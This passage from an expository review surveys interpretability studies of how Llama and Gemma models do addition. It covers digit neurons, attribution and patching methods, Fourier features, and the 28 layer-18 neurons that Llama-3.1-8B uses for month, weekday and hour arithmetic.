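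Baeumel and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and reported results for whichever worked best in each group. They began at the layers where patching showed that attention delivers the operands (in Llama-3-8B, layer 15 for the second operand and layer 16 for the first) and stopped at layer 24. On average, about 60% of the neurons in each of these layers belong to at least one group, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues kept. A Fisher score measures only how much a neuron's activity varies with the digits, and many neurons can vary this way without much influence on the answer.

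To test causation, Baeumel and colleagues ran one problem while giving one group of neurons its activations from another. For example, 347+231=578 and 347+512=859 would make a valid pair under their rules, because one operand stays the same and every digit of the other changes. If the groups are independent, swapping one group's activations should replace only one digit of 578. The last two columns of the table give the measured averages over 200 such pairs in Llama-3-8B.

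| Neurons that get values from 347+512 | Intended answer | Rise in the intended answer's probability | Pairs where it became the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 579 | 30.9 points | 51% |
| Tens | 558 | 22.8 points | 33% |
| Hundreds | 878 | 45.6 points | 68.5% |

The effect is selective but far from perfect. Answers in which only an untargeted digit was replaced hardly gained any probability. But when Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units neurons, the original answer lost 78.9 points, of which 30.9 went to the intended answer. Another 10.6 went to the answer in which the tens digit also changed, and about 30 went to answers that no combination of the two problems' digits can produce. The neurons for different digits are therefore better described as "largely separate" than "independent".

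Another intervention tested whether the units neurons also pass on carries. Giving them their values from 347+415=762 should change the answer from 578 to 572 if they represent only the units digit, or to 582 if they also pass on the carry. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so information about carries seems to reach the tens digit by some other route.

The neurons for each digit are spread over several MLPs. In every layer from 15 to 24, the units neurons had more similar activations for problems with the same units digits than for random pairs of problems. The average cosine similarity was 0.84 for same-digit pairs and 0.72 for random pairs at layer 15, and 0.58 and 0.34 at layer 24. Extending the swap to layer 28 made no significant difference, which is evidence against the digits arising in the last few layers. But no experiment separately swapped layers 15 to 20,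 which lie below the last third of the layers, and layers 21 to 24, which lie within it.

Heuristic neurons and digit neurons overlap. In a small sample, Baeumel and colleagues found a units neuron in layer 19 that responds to even results and a hundreds neuron in layer 23 that responds to results from 900 to 999. Their examples of neurons that respond to an operand's digit are in earlier layers, 15 and 17. We would expect this order if the model works from operands to results, but they chose these examples to illustrate the types of heuristic, not to compare layers.

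The digit neurons that Baeumel and colleagues found begin near the middle layers in Llama, but in Gemma 2 9B they are all in the last third. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the researchers swapped neurons in layers 39 to 56, a similar relative depth to the 8B model's range. The swaps succeeded less often than in the 8B model, in 15 to 33.5% of addition pairs. In Gemma, attention delivers the operands only at layer 28 of 42. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so at the "=" sign it needs only the hundreds digit. The researchers found a large hundreds group from layer 28 to the final layer, a smaller tens group that shrank sharply after layer 31, and no units group.

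### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

All these experiments used bare sums. A model might use other neurons for the same addition in a story or a Python program, especially since the stripped-down Llama-3-8B could add bare numbers but failed almost completely at addition in either form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models.

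For each format, they ranked the neurons in every layer from 16 upwards by their effect on the answer. Because patching every neuron is slow, they used gradients to pick 2,000 candidates per layer and patched only those. They measured three-way overlap as the number of neurons in all three lists divided by the number in at least one. This overlap was highest for lists of roughly 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists grew longer, so the formats mainly share their most important neurons. Three random lists of 100 from a layer of 14,336 neurons would have almost no neurons in common.

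Naganna and colleagues then tested the shared neurons in two ways. In the keep-only test, they set all the other neurons in the late MLPs to their average activations. Faithfulness for addition and subtraction approached that of the full model with roughly 100 to 500 neurons kept per layer, while faithfulness for multiplication and division improved more gradually. In the knockout test, they set only the shared neurons to their average activations, and faithfulness fell quickly. Random sets of neurons of the same size recovered much less faithfulness in the keep-only test and did little damage in the knockout test.

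In this keep-only test, all attention heads and the MLPs of layers 0 to 15 still processed the real problem. The result therefore shows that the shared neurons are sufficient within the late MLPs when the rest of the model runs normally, but not that the late layers are sufficient on their own. The keep-only test described earlier for attribution graphs is stricter because it runs the rest of the model on a different problem.

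In a further experiment, Naganna and colleagues took operands that the model handled correctly in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run to the failed one. When the successful run used words or code and the failed run used bare sums, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Changing a few hundred late neurons was enough to override the computation that layers 0 to 15 had set up in the failed run.

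Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats fail differently because the same neurons are in different states, not because each format has its own circuit. That seems right for the late MLPs. But the copied neurons may already have contained the finished answer, so the experiment does not show which layer computed it in the successful run. It also does not explain why the other run failed, which could be due to attention or the early layers.

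The shared neurons also have roughly similar functions in each format. Of the shared addition neurons, 53.9% received exactly the same set of heuristic labels for symbols, words and code. The average across the four operators was only 30.6%, although the sets of labels overlapped substantially.

The answer becomes readable at different layers in the three models. A linear probe first got more than half of the answers right at layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, 18 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, and 14 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. Within each model, this layer was the same for all three formats. In the smallest model it is the second-to-last layer, so computation that seems to happen in the upper middle of one model may seem to happen very late in another.

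### Tracing neurons without choosing the layers

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, without using a fixed range of layers or a fixed number of neurons per layer. They tried to reproduce findings that Anthropic had made with cross-layer transcoders.

Their attribution method, RelP, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output:

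attribution = activation × gradient of the output score

The output score is the sum of the five highest logits. As in an attribution graph, Arora and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed. They also hold the nonlinear part of each neuron fixed, which leaves a product of two numbers. Multiplying each number by its gradient counts that product twice. If the numbers are 3 and 2, for example, the product is 6, but each number gets a score of 6, for a total of 12. They therefore halve the gradients, so that a signal doesn't double in importance each time it passes through an MLP. One backward pass through the model then scores every neuron.

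Arora and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept neurons with an attribution of at least 0.5% of the output score. They then used AUROC to find neurons whose attribution depended on a property of the sum. AUROC here is the chance that a neuron has a higher attribution on a random problem with the property than on a random problem without it. A neuron scores 0.5 if its attribution is no better than chance at separating the two groups, 1 if its attribution is always higher on problems with the property, and 0 if it is always lower.

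Neuron 10677 in layer 21 scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1, and its attribution formed clean diagonal lines on the operand plot. Neuron 9178, also in layer 21, tracked whether the sum was odd or even. Neuron 9549 in layer 28 scored 0.891 for sums with a tens digit of 1. The tens-digit neurons were noisier than the ones-digit neurons, and Arora and colleagues suggest that they may represent the approximate size of the sum instead. To check for false positives, they looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by numbers such as 3 and 7, which have no special role in decimal addition, and found none.

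These examples come from much longer lists. The published list for the ones digit contains 40 different neurons with a score of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2:

| Layers | Ones-digit neurons |
|---|---|
| 19–20 | 3 |
| 21–23 | 11 |
| 24–26 | 8 |
| 27–29 | 10 |
| 30–31 | 8 |

Of the 40 neurons, 37 are in the last third of the layers, counting from layer 21. The neurons listed for the tens digit range from layer 18 to layer 31 and are also concentrated in the later layers. Arora and colleagues did not fix the number of neurons per layer, so their results are better evidence of how the neurons are distributed than results from studies that took the same number from each layer.

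The search still doesn't show that the model computes the last digit in the last third of its layers. A neuron in layer 28 could repeat or amplify a digit that a neuron in layer 19 had already computed, and the search would list both. It also looks for properties of the sum, so it would mostly miss neurons for single operands or particular digit pairs in any layer. The evidence for addition comes only from attribution. Arora and colleagues altered neurons in their study of state capitals, often with the predicted effect, but they report no such intervention for addition.

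The choice of unit can also change how the most influential units are distributed across layers, as it does with dictionaries. Arora and colleagues found that the most influential neurons for a grammar task in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B were spread fairly evenly over the layers. When they ranked the dimensions of the MLPs' outputs instead, the most influential ones were heavily concentrated in the last two layers.

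### How far the neurons are spread

In the 8B Llama models, some neurons respond to a relation between the operands or a property of the result. These neurons are spread over roughly the upper half of the layers, from about layer 15 or 16 to the end.

The first layer contains arithmetic neurons only if we include those that represent a single operand. In layer 0 of Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found one neuron that responds to numbers above 100, one that tracks whether a number ends in 8, and one that responds to numbers near 17 or 170. As few as 1% of the layer's neurons were enough for the circuit to work well. Neurons in this layer cannot represent a sum because the model has not yet combined information from the two operands.

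None of these studies searched the layers in between for neurons that combine two operands. The main reason to expect few such neurons is that attention delivers the operands separately at layers 15 and 16. This isn't conclusive, because blocking attention at layer 13 hurt the full model's performance on some three-number problems.

The studies also don't show how the computation is divided among the layers in the upper half. All the interventions altered neurons in many layers at once, so a few layers could do most of the computation while the others amplify the result. The 28 addition neurons found in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B would be consistent with this. An experimenter could check with a rescue test, ablating the neurons for properties of the sum in layers 16 to 20 and restoring those in layers 21 to 31 to their normal values.

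## Twenty-eight addition neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B

The strongest evidence that a mathematical computation happens in one layer comes partly from questions that don't look like arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 18 is just past the middle but before the last third, which begins at about layer 21.

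### Months, weekdays, hours and sums

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) had given good reason to expect a different method. It showed that language models represent months and weekdays as points around a circle, so a model could start at August, move six steps around a circle of twelve months and arrive at February without ever representing 14.

Feucht and colleagues tested every starting month with every offset from 1 to 24 months. They did the same for weekdays, with offsets of up to 14 days, and for hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to 48 hours. For comparison, they used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

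The model's mistakes are already evidence against the idea that it computes these answers on a circle. It answered every months question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% when the count ran past December. For hours, the figures were 100% and 61%. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so there is no obvious reason for it to cause more errors.

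### Searching for the layer

Patching the whole residual stream at a token moves everything stored there, including the operands, the result and the wording of the question. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for a few directions that carry one chosen quantity. The patched vector is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_o is the vector from the original prompt, h_c is the vector from a donor prompt, and R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces the original's coordinates along those k directions with the donor's and leaves the rest alone. If the vectors were just (3, 5) and (1, 9), and R picked out the first coordinate, the result would be (1, 5).

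The experimenter freezes the model and trains R until the patched model gives the answer that would be right if only the chosen quantity had changed. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and the donor asks for six months after October. The correct output depends on what R should isolate:

- If R isolates the starting month, the model should answer December, which is two months after October.
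- If R isolates the offset, it should answer October, which is six months after April.
- If R isolates the result, it should answer April, the donor's own answer.

Interchange accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer. For each task and quantity, Feucht and colleagues trained a separate R at the last token before and after the MLP of every layer, using 3,584 pairs for training and 512 others for testing. At layer 18 the best results were as follows:

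| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Sums (first and second number) | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Interchange accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points just after the MLP. The month may still be readable in the residual stream, since nothing has necessarily erased it. But changing it there no longer changes the answer, as we would expect if the later layers work from the sum.

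For ordinary addition, the two operands are much harder to separate even before the MLP, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that they are already partly combined by then. Their evidence for a single decisive layer is therefore clearer for months, weekdays and hours than for ordinary addition.

DAS may also find directions that the model does not normally use, because the training rewards any R that changes the answer in the right way. Testing on new pairs shows that R has not memorised the training pairs, but not that the model normally uses the directions R found. The experiments that follow are more convincing because they test effects that R was not trained to produce.

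### From August to 14 to February

For "six months after August", the experiments suggest this sequence:

1. At layer 15, attention copies the offset, 6, to the last token.
2. By about layer 18, attention has also brought the starting month, August, which the model treats as 8.
3. The MLP of layer 18 produces a representation of 14.
4. Later layers turn 14 into February.

To check the third step, Feucht and colleagues patched activations between tasks, using the result directions of both tasks together. When they inserted the layer 18 activations from "6+8=" into an unrelated months question, the model tended to answer February. Patching produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers comparable months questions correctly. On each of the three calendar and clock tasks, the patched model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

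The reverse patch should make the model answer a plain sum with 14. Feucht and colleagues inserted activations from months questions into prompts of the form "a+b=", and in more than 60% of cases the model gave either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher, such as 114. They suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified in months questions because those questions never require one.

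Pairs of questions with the same answer are the most informative. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but after patching they produced 3 and 15. If the patch had carried the month, both should have produced the same output. On months questions that the model answers incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30, the patch revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had apparently added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

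For weekdays, the patched sums came out 4 higher than expected, so Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5 instead of 1. In another experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Because they chose the numbering to fit the results, the weekday patches are weaker evidence than the others, but this doesn't affect the neuron ablations described below.

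Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find a circular arrangement of the months, weekdays or hours. They found one for the starting value at its token throughout the layers, but at the last token they could not reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the five main directions of variation, so they could have missed a fainter circle at layer 18.

This one question involves mathematical features both before and after layer 21. The sum is available after layer 18, and the circular representation of the answer develops in the last third of the layers. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the model converts the sum into the circular representation.

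### Numbers as points on circles

The directions that carry the sum also contain circles, but these are unrelated to months. A Fourier feature represents a number n as a point on a circle at the angle 360° × n/T, where T is the period. The model stores the sine and cosine of the angle along two directions. Feucht and colleagues credit earlier work with finding that language models represent numbers this way, including Zhou and colleagues' *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) and Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). The usual periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers.

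| Period | Angle for 14 | Angle for 15 | Angle for 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 288° | 0° | 288° |
| 10 | 144° | 180° | 144° |
| 20 | 252° | 270° | 72° |
| 100 | 50.4° | 54° | 86.4° |

Periods 2, 5 and 10 identify the last digit but do not distinguish 14 from 24. Period 100 does, but it places 14 and 15 only 3.6° apart on its circle, while period 2 places them on opposite sides. Citing Zhou and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues explain that the short periods refine the estimate that the long ones provide. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly combines a last digit with an approximate size.

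These representations are sometimes called helical because, if another direction increases with n, a point moving around one of the circles traces a helix.

To find the features in Llama, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to predict the sine and cosine of the sum's angle for every period up to 150. They applied the layer 18 probes to the other tasks without retraining. In the month, weekday and hour tasks, the intermediate sums lay on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, even though months, weekdays and hours repeat in cycles of 12, 7 and 24.

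Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. With a period of 10, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Together they make 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the angle for 14. To get the sine of that angle from the two operands, the model has to multiply:

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The probes help show when addition begins. If the operands vary independently over whole cycles, a linear probe that can read x and y only separately can't predict any of the variation in sin(x + y), because it can't form the products sin x cos y and cos x sin y. It can succeed only if the model has already combined the operands. The probes began to detect the sum's Fourier features at around layer 15, where the operands start to reach the last token. The operands of a plain sum are also hard to separate before the MLP of layer 18. Together, these results suggest that the model does some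 of the addition before that MLP.

### Steering with a factor of ten

To test whether the model uses these features, Feucht and colleagues changed them. For each period, they took the two probe readings s and c and calculated the radius of the point, r = √(s² + c²). They then moved the point to the angle θ of a different number:

new h = h + (αr sin θ − s) w_s / ‖w_s‖² + (αr cos θ − c) w_c / ‖w_c‖²

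Here w_s and w_c are the directions that the two probes read. If α were 1, the point would move to the new angle and stay at its original distance from the centre. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. Changing it to 6 moves the point on the circle with period 10 from 252° to 216°, and the model should answer June instead of July.

On average across many prompts, steering made the intended answer likely in all four tasks, but results for single prompts were uneven. Steering worked well for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

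These results used α = 10, which made the altered features ten times as strong as the originals. Feucht and colleagues take the need for such a high value as a sign that the features at layer 18 may not fully override what happens later. Later layers might have access to the operands and recalculate part of the sum, or layer 18 might carry information about the sum in directions that the probes miss. Only the first explanation would weaken the claim that the addition happens in one layer. In either case, an effect at ten times the normal strength shows that later layers can respond to these directions, but it is weaker evidence of how much those layers normally rely on them.

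### Choosing and removing the neurons

The neurons provide a more direct test, because ablating them doesn't require an exaggerated signal. Feucht and colleagues took the subspace that carries the result after layer 18 and asked which neurons of that layer's MLP write into it. For a neuron that writes the vector d, they calculated

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

which is 1 if d lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The subspace for sums has 16 dimensions out of 4,096, so a random vector would score about √(16/4096), or 0.06. Looking at the distribution of scores, Feucht and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4. Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, 28 passed for sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. With the exception of one neuron for hours, those that passed for the other tasks were all among the 28.

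The table gives the accuracy after zeroing these neurons, and after zeroing all the other neurons in the same MLP instead. The first three rows cover offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unaltered model | 28 neurons set to zero | Only the 28 kept in this MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
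| Sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

Removing 0.2% of one layer's neurons therefore lowers accuracy on sums by about 70 percentage points, while removing the other 99.8% lowers it by about eight. The second result is also a control for the first, because if removing all 14,308 other neurons has so little effect, removing a random 28 of them would be unlikely to have much.

The "only the 28 kept" condition changes only the MLP in layer 18. The attention heads in every layer and the other 31 MLPs still process the real problem, so the result means that the model needs little else from that MLP, not that 28 neurons can add by themselves.

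The 24% accuracy that remains on sums is also well above chance, so other neurons in layer 18, or other layers, must be able to supply some of the answers. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons only in layer 18, so nearby layers may also have similar ones. Extending the ablation to neurons with the same periods in layers 15 to 17 and 19 to 24 would help explain the remaining accuracy. Other experiments on Llama models have already found neurons for the digits of a sum in several of those layers.

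Most of the errors in the second-to-last column for sums occur when both operands are large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some long-period neurons, which the model would need for large sums.

Removing the 28 neurons also lowers accuracy when the question is worded differently, but keeping only them does not always preserve it. When a question about weekdays began "Today is" and asked what day it would be, removing the neurons cut accuracy from 95.2% to 50.0%, and keeping only them gave 97.6%. For a question about the time of a flight, the unaltered model's accuracy was only 39.5%. Removing the neurons reduced that to 23.0%, and keeping only them reduced it to 20.3%, so for this wording the model also needed something else from the layer.

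### How the neurons add

Each neuron's activity rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each period. For "four hours after 18:00", the group with period 5 should point to the angle for 22, which is 144°. Each neuron can only push along one fixed line, but several neurons pushing along different lines with different strengths together point roughly to the right angle.

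Each Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so it is well suited to the multiplication this requires. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the offset. In neuron 8887, for instance, one factor responds to hours that are multiples of 5, and the other to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On plain sums, both factors depend on both operands in all 28 neurons.

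The group with period 2 has two neurons. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when two even numbers are added. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two to zero, the model's probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The model still had roughly the right value but distinguished less well between adjacent numbers.

This may also explain why a list of neurons for particular last digits, such as the one for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, can begin above layer 18. A neuron that contributes to a circle is active to varying degrees for many last digits, so a search for neurons specific to one digit could easily miss it.

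### Checking the list by gradients

Another group tried to recover the list with a method that doesn't use DAS. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, scored each neuron by

|h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p(ŷ) is the probability of the model's most likely next token. The score estimates how much the prediction depends on the neuron. They averaged it over 256 prompts for each task and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18.

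These 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for sums, 20 of the 26 for hours, 13 of the 16 for months and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. A random set of 40 would contain only 0.08 of the 28 on average. The overlap supports the choice of neurons but not the choice of layer, because the ranking covered only layer 18. The check is also not fully independent, because Fel, Haklay and Lewis worked on both papers and the prompts came from the earlier one.

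A larger experiment in the same paper does provide evidence about where addition neurons sit. Shilov and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text. They recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer at each prompt's last token, then grouped neurons from layers 0 to 29 that repeatedly appeared together. One group supports addition and has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19.

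One prompt for this group of eight neurons gave the number of active cases as 43 and ended with "40 at the border and". The model continued with "three". After Shilov and colleagues removed the group, the most likely continuation became "four". On a range of addition prompts, the prediction was largely preserved when they kept the group but removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the tested layers.

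The search found addition neurons at layer 18 without being directed there, so it is better evidence about location than the list of 40. But it doesn't fully map addition in the model, because a group could pass the tests on only some of the layers it spans, and the search missed anything that happens before the last token. A group for multiplication contained 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21, so multiplication may be spread over more layers.

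### Removing transcoder features

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* addresses whether dictionary features would locate the addition in the same place as neuron ablations do. In three open-source transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the features that write to the subspace found by Feucht and colleagues. Most of these features closely match one of the addition neurons, and their activity forms similar patterns when plotted against the two operands.

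Removing the contributions of these features cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and removing the neurons themselves had a similar effect. A weaker group of features also writes to the subspace but doesn't match the neurons well. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this group as an artifact of training the transcoders.

Of the experiments covered here, this one comes closest to testing whether dictionary features for a mathematical computation matter at a specific layer, but it doesn't test attribution-graph nodes. In its main account of the experiment, the paper identifies the features by where they write and which neurons they match, and doesn't mention an attribution graph. Elsewhere, it uses attribution graphs to measure how common neuron-like features are, but only for passages of ordinary text.

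An attribution graph would have included features from every layer, whereas starting from a subspace at layer 18 leads only to features at layer 18. The result therefore confirms that the transcoders capture a computation researchers had already located, but it doesn't show that someone using transcoders alone would have found it there. Because the features nearly copy the neurons, the agreement between the two ablations is also less surprising than it would be between two unrelated methods.

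A graph-based version of the experiment would select influential sum features in every layer for the prompt "6+8=", then compare the effects of ablating those at layer 18 and ablating an equally influential set from other layers.

### Fourier directions in Gemma 4

The mechanism may differ in other models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study addition and subtraction in Gemma 4 12B, which has 48 layers. They ranked the directions DAS found by how closely they aligned with Fourier features, then tested how much of the full effect on the answer the top-ranked directions could reproduce. They ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B.

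| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the full effect from the 11 most Fourier-aligned directions | 84% | 23% |
| Average squared cosine between those directions and the Fourier features | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Interventions on Fourier features that made the intended number the top prediction | 52% | About 5% |

Gemma 4 has circular arrangements of numbers, but changing them has little effect on its answers. Changing its other 11 directions alone reproduces only about 7% of the effect, so most of the effect appears only when all 22 change together. A different group's results for Llama broadly support the importance of Fourier features in that model, although steering failed in almost half of the cases.

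This contrast concerns directions within the residual stream, not layers. A model could add in a single layer and store the sum in directions that have little to do with circles, or it could store the sum on circles that many layers help to build. So the weaker role of Fourier features in Gemma 4 isn't evidence against addition happening in a narrow band of layers. But because of that weaker role, a search for neurons that write to Fourier directions might miss the neurons that matter for addition.

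The same paper also reports results by depth for Gemma 4. Linear probes detect only a weak signal for the result in the earlier layers. Their accuracy rises sharply around layer 35, where the circular arrangement also emerges, becoming most stable at layers 42 to 44. Layer 35 is in the last third of the model, so if probe accuracy is a fair guide, the result appears at a greater relative depth than in Llama, where interventions can access it after layer 18 of 32.

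The way Gemma 4 writes numbers could explain some of these differences. Llama's vocabulary has a single token for a number such as 52, but Gemma 4 writes the 5 and then the 2. Juan and colleagues trained DAS mainly at layer 43, at the last token before the answer, when the model is about to choose the first digit. They split the 22 directions into nine that align with the output scores of the ten digits and 13 that have no direct effect on those scores. For two numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, changing those 13 directions left the first digit unchanged but redirected the second digit in 77.6% of cases.

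At layer 43, Gemma 4 is therefore preparing one digit while storing the rest of the number for later. There is no particular reason for directions that choose between digit tokens to align with circles, so measuring them could understate how important Fourier features are where the sum first forms. However, Juan and colleagues also tried Fourier steering at other layers and token positions where the result develops, and it stayed near chance. To test whether Gemma 4 adds in one layer, an experimenter could train DAS separately for the two operands and the result, before and after each MLP, and look for the abrupt exchange that Feucht and colleagues found at layer 18 of Llama.
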